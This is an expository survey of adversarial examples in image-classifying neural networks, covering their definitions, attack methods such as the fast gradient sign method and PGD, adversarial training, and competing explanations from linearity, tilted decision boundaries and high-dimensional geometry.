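# Adversarial examples in neural networks: what they are, how they are explained, and how they are described

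## What adversarial examples are and how they are found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually by very little, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong even though the correct answer hasn't changed. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a photograph to a category such as "panda" or "airplane". Researchers have also built adversarial examples for speech recognisers, malware detectors and game-playing programs. They have known of the effect in neural networks since 2013 and can produce it on demand, but they still disagree about its cause.

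The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015). They took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and added a faint, precisely calculated pattern to it. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern on its own looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

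### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values, x, and returns one score per class. The list has 784 values for a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, and 3,072 for a thumbnail photograph from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include frogs, ships and trucks. The classifier's answer, f(x), is the class with the highest score. A final step usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the "confidence" reported in examples like the panda is the highest of these probabilities. The network computes it from the image alone, so it can be very high when the answer is wrong.

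A network's output depends on its input and on its parameters, θ, which often number in the millions. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average of a loss function, L, over a set of labelled images. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. To choose each adjustment, the training procedure computes a gradient, which lists how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. The same calculation can hold the parameters fixed and give the gradient with respect to the image, which lists how the loss changes when each pixel value changes slightly. Nearly every method of making adversarial examples relies on this second gradient.

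An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each answer, and the surface where the answer switches is the decision boundary. An adversarial example is a point very near the original image but on the wrong side of a boundary.

### Three ways of defining the term

Write y for the correct label of x and δ for the perturbation, the change that someone adds to the image. In the form that Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, give as standard, x + δ is an adversarial example when

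$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne y .$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget, which is meaningful only together with p, the norm used to measure the perturbation's size. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) explain the usual norms in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, however many pixels change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which stays small when many pixels shift slightly and grows when a few shift a lot. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

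The condition f(x + δ) ≠ y describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses this stronger condition in its definition, which says that for any chosen class, there is an input close to x that the network assigns to that class.

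Adversarial examples can also be defined by intent instead of distance. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that the literature had no consistent definition, and defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) uses the same wording. Under this definition, the attacker doesn't need to start from an original image, and can make any change, however large.

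Adversarial examples can also be defined by human judgment. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on human viewers, drops the norm limit. It instead requires that a person would give the original and altered images the same label, that the model classified the original correctly and the altered image incorrectly, and that nobody viewing the altered image alone would think it had been doctored. A colour shift across a whole photograph can meet all these requirements while exceeding any reasonable limit on pixel changes.

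Most experiments use distance for a practical reason: a computer can check it millions of times without asking anybody. But it stands in for something else, namely that the correct label has not changed, and the stand-in can fail. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the formal definitions by what each compares the model's new answer with. Write x′ for the altered image and c for the true label. Suppose someone alters a 3, which the model reads correctly, until it really is an 8:

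| Definition | Condition | The model now answers "8" | The model still answers "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | counts | does not count |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | counts | does not count |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | does not count | counts |

Only the error-region definition gives the sensible result in both columns. But experimenters can seldom use it because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, nobody has labelled the altered images. In practice, they keep ε small and assume the true label stays the same. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, note that the three definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbations are small. They differ more in other cases. For a simple learning problem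 on bit strings, Diochnos and colleagues got significantly different measures of robustness from the three. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) builds the assumption that the label stays the same into its definition, so a perturbation that changes the true label cannot be adversarial.

An adversarial change can be visible. Imperceptible changes are common in the image literature, but *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of medical scans, treats imperceptibility as an additional requirement that many applications impose. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel move by a quarter of the range from black to white, which is easy to see but leaves the digit readable. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, visibility does not matter to the attacker because viewers notice the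 change but do not mind it. Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match without permission crops the picture or re-films it from a television so that the automatic copyright matcher misses it.

### From spam filters to image networks

Research on adversarial examples began with spam. Serban and colleagues date the first publication to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got junk mail past linear filters, which score a message by adding up a weight for each feature. Lowd and Meek followed in 2005. These attacks added words that are typical of legitimate mail. For some years many researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could use the gradient to evade those too, including support vector machines (then a leading type of classifier) and small neural networks.

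Later the same year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave adversarial examples their name. The paper studied networks that had just transformed image recognition and that nobody was attacking. Unlike a spam message stuffed with innocent words, which looks different from the original message, the altered images in the paper looked the same as the originals.

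Their method was a search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, l:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = l, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m .$$

The last condition keeps all m pixel values within the legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they replaced the strict demand for label l with a penalty and minimised

$$c\,|\delta| + L(x+\delta,\, l).$$

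The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second grows as the network becomes less likely to output l. The constant c sets their relative weight. For a given c, a standard optimisation routine called L-BFGS finds a good δ. The researchers then searched for a value of c that produced the label l with little distortion. The result approximates the smallest perturbation but is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

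The search succeeded for every image tried on every network studied. For AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, with pixel values from 0 to 1. AlexNet classified all the published examples, which were picked at random, as "ostrich".

Two controls in the same work matter more for the later debate than the ostrich examples. One used random noise and showed that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, calculated perturbations with a typical size of 0.063 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. With random noise about sixteen times as large, the digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

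The other control tested transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to mislead another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained one network on each half. Adversarial examples made against the first network raised the second network's error to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. But when they enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the second network got 43% wrong, versus 2.7% for noise of that size. The two networks shared no training images, so the perturbations could not be exploiting quirks that one of them had memorised, and any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for this.

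### One step along the gradient, and many steps

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The reasoning takes one line of algebra. Close to x, treat the loss as a linear function of the pixels. A perturbation δ then changes the loss by the sum of δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel i. If no pixel may move by more than ε, each term is largest when its pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, and the total is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. A pixel with a tiny gradient therefore moves exactly as far as one with a large gradient. The whole computation costs one backward pass through the network. (That so crude a formula works at all is the starting point of the argument that networks are vulnerable because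 they are too linear.)

With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised a network's error rate from about 1% on normal digits to 89.4% on altered ones, which the network misclassified with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The panda example also comes from this formula, with ε = 0.007. That corresponds to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, but the perturbation is applied to the network's input values, which are more finely graded. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* notes that the perturbation leaves the 8-bit version of the picture unchanged, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that a standard PNG file could not store it. The "panda" and the "gibbon" would be identical files if saved in the usual way. The field's most reproduced picture therefore shows a real property of the network's arithmetic, but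 nobody could carry out that attack by supplying a photograph.

A linear approximation gets worse the further one moves from x. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient at each:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
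3. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the legal range.
4. Go back to the beginning, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale and compared the methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. At the smallest budget, the one-step formula roughly halved the accuracy of a network called Inception v3, but larger budgets reduced it little further until ε reached 32. Repeated steps misled the network more often at every budget below 48, with finer changes to the images. A targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising it for the right one. They chose the class that the network considered least likely, because otherwise the method tends to produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They warn that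 no method is guaranteed to mislead the network, which still labels some of the altered images correctly.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the repeated method its lasting form and the name under which most people now use it, projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

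The projection Π moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, this is the clipping step. Mądry and colleagues also started from random points within the budget. For each of a handful of test images, they ran the procedure from 100,000 starting points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but they noted that there might be isolated points with higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

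All these methods need the network's parameters, so researchers call them white-box attacks. In the black-box case, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. The attacker can still attack by transfer, which OpenAI describes as training a substitute model on the target's answers, making adversarial examples against the substitute, and submitting those to the target. A threat model is a description of which case applies, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker can change. The attacker may control individual pixel values, for instance, or only an object in front of a camera, as in the experiments with stop signs.

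### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

If a network fails on adversarial examples, one can add them to its training set with the correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on MNIST, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and got the test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for a network of the same size trained with the best conventional technique. The faster formula let Goodfellow and colleagues generate new examples against the current network throughout training. The error on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence on those it still misclassified was 81.4%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same size, and those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples.

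Mądry and colleagues wrote the procedure as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner problem is the attack, which means finding the worst perturbation of each image within the budget. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on those worst cases. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the parameters on the results. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they had. Later methods have raised the CIFAR-10 figure.

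Percentages like these are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when attacked within the budget. The true robust accuracy is the share for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but an unsuccessful one may have missed a perturbation that would have worked, because nobody can try them all. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

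Weak attacks have more than once misled the field about how robust a defence is. A defence called defensive distillation seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks that broke it. Such misleading results often come from gradient masking, which OpenAI explains with a thought experiment. Take a model that outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and make it output only "airplane". A tiny change to the image now leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes the remedy most evaluators have since adopted, AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks by Croce and Hein. Many trusted defences scored markedly lower when tested with it.

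For some models, certified defences provide a lower bound on robust accuracy. They come with a proof that no perturbation within a given radius of a particular image changes the model's answer, though for some methods the proof holds only with high probability. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack.

Even an exact robust accuracy figure would be an average, and Jung and Szyller object that "90% robust accuracy" gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. They devised a test to find such weak spots. They picked training images that a reference model placed close to a decision boundary and gave them the runner-up class as a false label. They then trained a new model with PGD-based adversarial training and checked whether a small perturbation would bring back the true label. It did so for 91.1% of the images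 whose false label the model had learned, while a standard attack at the same budget succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images. Part of that gap is expected, since a false label on a borderline image should be easy to reverse, but the result still shows that one overall percentage can hide very fragile regions.

### Errors of other kinds

Every classifier also makes mistakes on unmodified images. Diochnos and colleagues point out that, under the error-region definition, the adversarial error rate is the same as the ordinary test error when the permitted distance is zero. In practice, adversarial examples differ from ordinary test errors because someone has to search for them near an image that the model classifies correctly.

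Random corruption, such as sensor noise, involves no search, and networks tolerate far more of it than of adversarial perturbation. In Goodfellow and colleagues' geometric explanation, random changes are as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so their effects mostly cancel over thousands of pixels, while the changes in an adversarial perturbation all push the loss in the same direction.

Poisoning happens earlier than an adversarial attack, which doesn't change the training data or the model's parameters. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, so the resulting model is faulty from the start. For example, Nightshade, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2023, lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them malfunction.

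Finally, a network can confidently assign a class to an image that shows nothing recognizable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune called these fooling images in 2014; an older name is rubbish-class examples. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST, and for 98.35% of them it gave some digit a probability above one half. Such an image has no correct label among the ten digits for a perturbation to preserve, so definitions by distance or human judgement exclude it. A definition by intent includes it if an attacker made it on purpose. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error on random noise to zero through training, but adding one gradient-sign step to the noise caused errors again.

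## The explanation from linearity and tilted decision boundaries

Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples, also proposed the first possible explanation for them. They suggested that adversarial examples are low-probability "pockets" in input space, too rare for random sampling to find. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which a random draw from the number line almost never hits, even though there are some arbitrarily close to every point.

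Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, later gave an example of a classifier that behaves this way. It labels numbers by their sign, but gives every rational number the wrong label. Testing it on random numbers would never reveal an error, although there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. To explain why training would produce such a strange rule, Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that deep networks are highly non-linear, so their output can change sharply between nearby inputs.

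Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the pocket explanation a year later, for three reasons. One was that linear classifiers, which work like the early spam filters, also have adversarial examples, even though a linear function cannot bend and so has no pockets. In Szegedy and colleagues' measurements on MNIST, an average change of 0.062 per pixel reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to zero, and 0.058 did the same for a network with two hidden layers.

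The transfer of adversarial examples between networks was another reason to doubt that errors occur at isolated points. If they did, separately trained networks would be unlikely to misclassify the same inputs, and even less likely to give them the same wrong label.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" moves an image of a 4 step by step along the gradient-sign direction and records the network's score for each digit. The scores change in long, nearly straight lines as ε, the size of the perturbation, changes, and the wrong answers persist over a wide range of ε.

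That test followed a single direction, but Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested many in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for about 50 directions. They also sampled random mixtures of these directions, but could measure only part of that sample (at least 40% for ordinarily trained networks) because the other directions left the legal range of pixel values before reaching the boundary. The boundary stayed close to the image throughout, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets.

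There is also evidence against the "low-probability" half of the guess. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites a demonstration that adversarial examples can occur in regions where ordinary data are dense.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues' own explanation starts from the precision of a digital image. An 8-bit file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes of that size. A linear classifier may not. Its score for an image x is w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. If someone adds a perturbation δ that moves no pixel by more than ε, the score changes by

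$$w\cdot(x+\delta)-w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i\delta_i\;\le\;\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| .$$

The gradient sign formula reaches this maximum exactly, because the gradient of a linear score is w. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the maximum is εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a linear model gives each value a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, changing every value by 1/255 in the worst direction shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, that is enough to turn 95% confidence in the right class into 95% confidence in the wrong one. If the changes are the same size but have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel. Their sum then typically grows with the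 square root of the number of values, so the shift is about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller.

Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages inside pictures. A linear model responds to the part of an image that lines up with its weights, even when the rest of the image is much stronger.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the explanation to deep networks, which aren't linear, by hypothesizing that these networks are still "too linear" to resist a perturbation designed for a linear model. Engineers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. A ReLU, the most common unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

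If so, a single step along the gradient should be enough to make them misclassify an input, and it often was. The MNIST network described earlier, a maxout network, had an error rate of 89.4% on the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images. Shallow models were also vulnerable. A softmax classifier with no hidden layer misclassified 99.9% of altered digits, though with a lower average confidence of 79.3%. For logistic regression, where the formula is exact, the error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

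They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, a highly nonlinear model that responds strongly only to inputs near a stored template. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. This result is consistent with linearity being the cause. However, when they tried to train deeper RBF networks, every model that could resist the perturbations had a high error on its training set.

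The same view offers an explanation of transfer. If all these networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, they should share its weaknesses. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples against the maxout network and ran the softmax classifier and the RBF network on them. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The softmax classifier's higher agreement favours the linear account. But 54.3% is high for a model that supposedly works differently, and Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

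The success of a single step shows that the loss keeps rising in that direction for long enough to reach a boundary, but not why the boundary was so near. In the ImageNet comparison described earlier, many small steps misled the network more often than one large step for most limits on perturbation size. If the score were truly linear, recomputing the gradient between steps would not have helped.

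In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran a controlled test of the role of linearity. They trained several copies of a small MNIST network with increasing penalties on large weights and attacked them all with the gradient sign method. The networks' confidence on adversarial examples differed clearly, but their accuracy curves kept crossing. The researchers concluded that linearity is related to the high confidence, but that the accuracy results could not settle whether it causes the errors. Even this conclusion is too strong, because a network with smaller weights is not necessarily less linear.

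### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin thought the argument about adding up small changes was faulty even for linear models. The shift w·δ grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original score w·x, and what matters is their ratio. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) to tell 3s from 7s at each size. Both models had a 2.7% error rate. Getting each model to misclassify 99% of the test digits required perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths equal about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions hadn't made the classifier more vulnerable.

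The objection holds for enlarged digits but not for every kind of data. An enlarged image mostly repeats the same information, so its score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n. If the inputs vary independently, their contributions to the score partly cancel, and the score grows only with the square root of n, while the adversarial shift still grows in proportion to n. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, worked out this second case exactly for inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. In one of their examples, flipping half of the labels takes a perturbation of about 1/√n of a typical input's length, which is 3.6% for 784 inputs and 0.26% for 150,528. Photographs lie between the two cases, since neighbouring pixels are similar but not identical.

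Tanay and Griffin's other objection was based on a toy problem in which a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half weights near one. A black half then scores 0, a white half scores 5,000, and the boundary lies at 2,500. Moving every pixel by 1/255 shifts the score by only about 20. To reach the boundary, one has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and then a person couldn't name the class either. Linearity and high-dimensional input are therefore not sufficient, even together, to produce adversarial examples.

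Vilucchio and colleagues' formula shows what else is needed. Suppose that a linear rule determines the true labels, and allow only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged. When size is measured by Euclidean length, such a perturbation can change the model's answer on x if and only if

$$\epsilon\,\|w_\perp\|_2\;\ge\;|w\cdot x| ,$$

where w⊥ is the part of the model's weight vector at right angles to the true one. In the black-and-white problem the model has found the true direction, w⊥ is practically zero, and no small ε will do. Under their assumptions about the data, though, even the best possible estimate from a limited sample has some error in its direction. The exemption is real but rarely available.

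Tanay and Griffin offer a rival explanation, in which natural images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A decision boundary can separate the classes on the sheet and extend beyond it at a shallow angle, passing very close to images that it classifies correctly. A small push off the sheet is then enough to take one of these images across the boundary.

For a linear classifier, a single angle describes this. Draw a line between the average image of one class, i, and the average image of the other, j. The nearest-centroid classifier puts its boundary at right angles to this line. Let θ be the angle by which another classifier's boundary tilts away from that position. If the two classes are equally large, the average distance from the training images to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

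$$d=\tfrac12\,\|j-i\|\cos\theta .$$

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) derives this formula and illustrates it in a plane. All the images lie along one line, with one class on each side of a gap. A boundary that crosses the line in the gap separates the classes perfectly at any angle. It stays well away from the images if it is perpendicular to the line, but passes close to all of them if it runs almost along the line. A classifier in only two dimensions can therefore be perfectly accurate and very easy to mislead. *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (Tanay, 2018) compares this example with one that has 785 dimensions and no tilt, and concludes that high dimensionality is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for adversarial examples.

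A tilted boundary can lie close to the data in any number of dimensions, but many dimensions are needed to make random perturbations unlikely to cross it. In two dimensions, a random perturbation crosses the boundary about as easily as a calculated one. Real networks tolerate random noise far better than adversarial perturbations, and Tanay and Griffin's 2016 paper itself attributes this to the small chance that a random perturbation in high dimensions points towards the boundary.

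Ordinary accuracy tests also do not detect the tilt if the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin calculated a case in which the variance along that direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. In this case, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifier's answers. By the cosine formula, it also brings the boundary more than six times closer to the average image, provided the direction of the tilt is perpendicular to the line between the class averages.

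They attribute this tilting to overfitting. They returned to the black-and-white problem and replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can classify reliably. With a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation), the SVM ignored most of the noise images and its boundary tilted by only 3% of a right angle. Without the penalty, it fitted all of them, its boundary tilted by 97%, and it became vulnerable to faint, meaningless-looking perturbations like those that mislead GoogLeNet. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from about 5% to 92% of a right angle, and the test error was lowest between these extremes.

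The penalty works only if it acts on the pixel values themselves. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data before training so that every direction had equal variance, a common step, the SVM's test error was only 1.5%, but the distance from an image to its adversarial example was around 10⁻¹⁸. The rescaling had magnified directions that contained almost nothing except rounding error, and the boundary had tilted along them.

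Vilucchio and colleagues' analysis supports the part about low variance. They compared two classifiers that were equally well aligned with the true rule, and the one with its misaligned weights in low-variance directions was more vulnerable. The formula above explains this, because these weights add to w⊥ on the left but hardly affect the scores of real images on the right.

For deep networks, tilting is still a conjecture. *The dimpled Manifold Model* points out that Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only the linear case, and Tanay wrote that the simple picture does not apply to modern networks, whose boundaries are too convoluted to show in one plane. Overfitting also doesn't easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on separate halves of MNIST have different stray images to overfit, yet some adversarial examples mislead both. The halves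 may share their low-variance directions even though they share no images, but the SVM experiments didn't test that.

### How linear networks are near an image

Both explanations rest on linear models, so it matters how linear a deep network is over the short distance between an image and its adversarial counterpart. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an exact way to measure this. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, meaning that it behaves as one linear function until some unit switches on or off, and then as another. The algorithm follows a straight line through the input space, layer by layer, and finds every point where a unit switches. This gives all the linear pieces along the line without sampling.

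They applied it to the line from an image to the version altered by the gradient sign method, and to lines of the same length in random directions. The line to the adversarial example crossed many pieces, usually more than a random line did. If the network were strictly linear, the image and its adversarial example would lie on the same piece. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of cases ranged from 0.99 to 1.76. So adversarial directions tend to be more non-linear than random ones, but in about a quarter of cases they were not.

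Counting pieces can mislead because neighbouring pieces may have almost the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece along the way. The average discrepancy was more than 250%. They concluded that this falsified the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

They falsified the assumption that the gradient stays the same along the path, but the explanation needs only a weaker one. For small changes to add up, the gradient only has to keep pointing partly in the direction of the perturbation, so that the loss keeps rising. A gradient with 150,528 entries can change a great deal in other directions while the loss still rises. The measurements do not contradict the linear view's claims that many tiny changes combine into a large one, that this is why calculated perturbations have so much more effect than random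 noise, and that adversarial examples fill broad regions.

The claim that networks are too linear is much harder to defend. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist adversarial examples than in ordinary ones. Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of ordinary test images, and that adversarial training flattened it and moved it further away. The more robust networks were therefore more linear, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had expected robustness to require more non-linearity. Their formula is still consistent with this result, because it depends on how large the weights are compared with the score, so even a perfectly linear function can be robust if its slope is gentle.

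*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training also undoes the tilt along the low-variance directions, which would explain why perturbations made against robust networks stay closer to the sheet of natural images. Paiton and colleagues' measurements of distance and curvature can't confirm the conjecture, because neither gives the angle between the boundary and the data.

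Work on diffusion models, which remove noise from an image step by step, also suggests that linearity is a good but incomplete approximation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that a flat boundary describes the region of adversarial examples well. But optimised perturbations did more damage than random ones that were equally well aligned with a reference adversarial direction, so the optimiser evidently used some curvature as well.

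The linear view is still used as a working assumption. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) presents a method for altering images so that networks trained on them learn little of use. The paper measures how linear a network has become by how much accuracy it loses to the gradient sign method, taking a larger loss to mean a more linear network. Sotoudeh and Thakur's counts suggest that this measure would be wrong for adversarially trained networks, which lose less accuracy to such perturbations but have fewer linear pieces.

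## The explanation from high-dimensional geometry

In 2018, several research groups proposed that much of the problem comes from the number of dimensions. They argued that in a space with thousands of dimensions, any boundary between classes passes close to almost every image, wherever training puts the boundary. The explanations from linearity and from tilted boundaries instead attribute the problem to the trained network.

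### Why most points lie near an edge

The argument relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many dimensions, most points lie close to the edge of any set of moderate size. For example, 10,000 coin tosses give between 4,900 and 5,100 heads about 95% of the time. Suppose we divide all possible sequences into those with more heads than tails and the rest. For nearly every sequence, turning over about 100 coins or fewer, 1% of the total, would move it into the other group. With ten coins, the comparable number is about three, or 30%.

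No equal split of the sequences keeps them farther from the dividing line, on the whole, than splitting them by number of heads. Mathematicians call such a result an isoperimetric inequality. The name comes from the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with the same area.

Much smaller sets also have edges close to almost every point. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a result by Diochnos and colleagues about strings of n bits. If a classifier gets 1% of the strings wrong, an attacker who can change a number of bits proportional to √n can raise the error rate to 50%. For 10,000 bits, about 116 changes are enough. If the classifier gets only one string in ten million wrong, the attacker still needs only about 260 changes, because the bell curve falls so steeply that even a very rare set must begin near the middle.

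### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), looked for this effect in trained networks. They invented a task in which a network must tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

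The researchers then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns each point to its own sphere after every step, so the altered point always keeps its true label. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors with the same attack.

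They also proved a limit that applies to any model on this task. If the model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \approx \frac{z_\mu}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33 and the distance is 0.10. For one error in ten million, z is 5.2 and the distance is 0.23. The worst case for an attacker is a model that gathers all its errors in a single round cap, and even that cap reaches nearly to the equator, where most of the sphere's surface lies. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Whenever a network made enough errors to count, its average distance was close to the limit.

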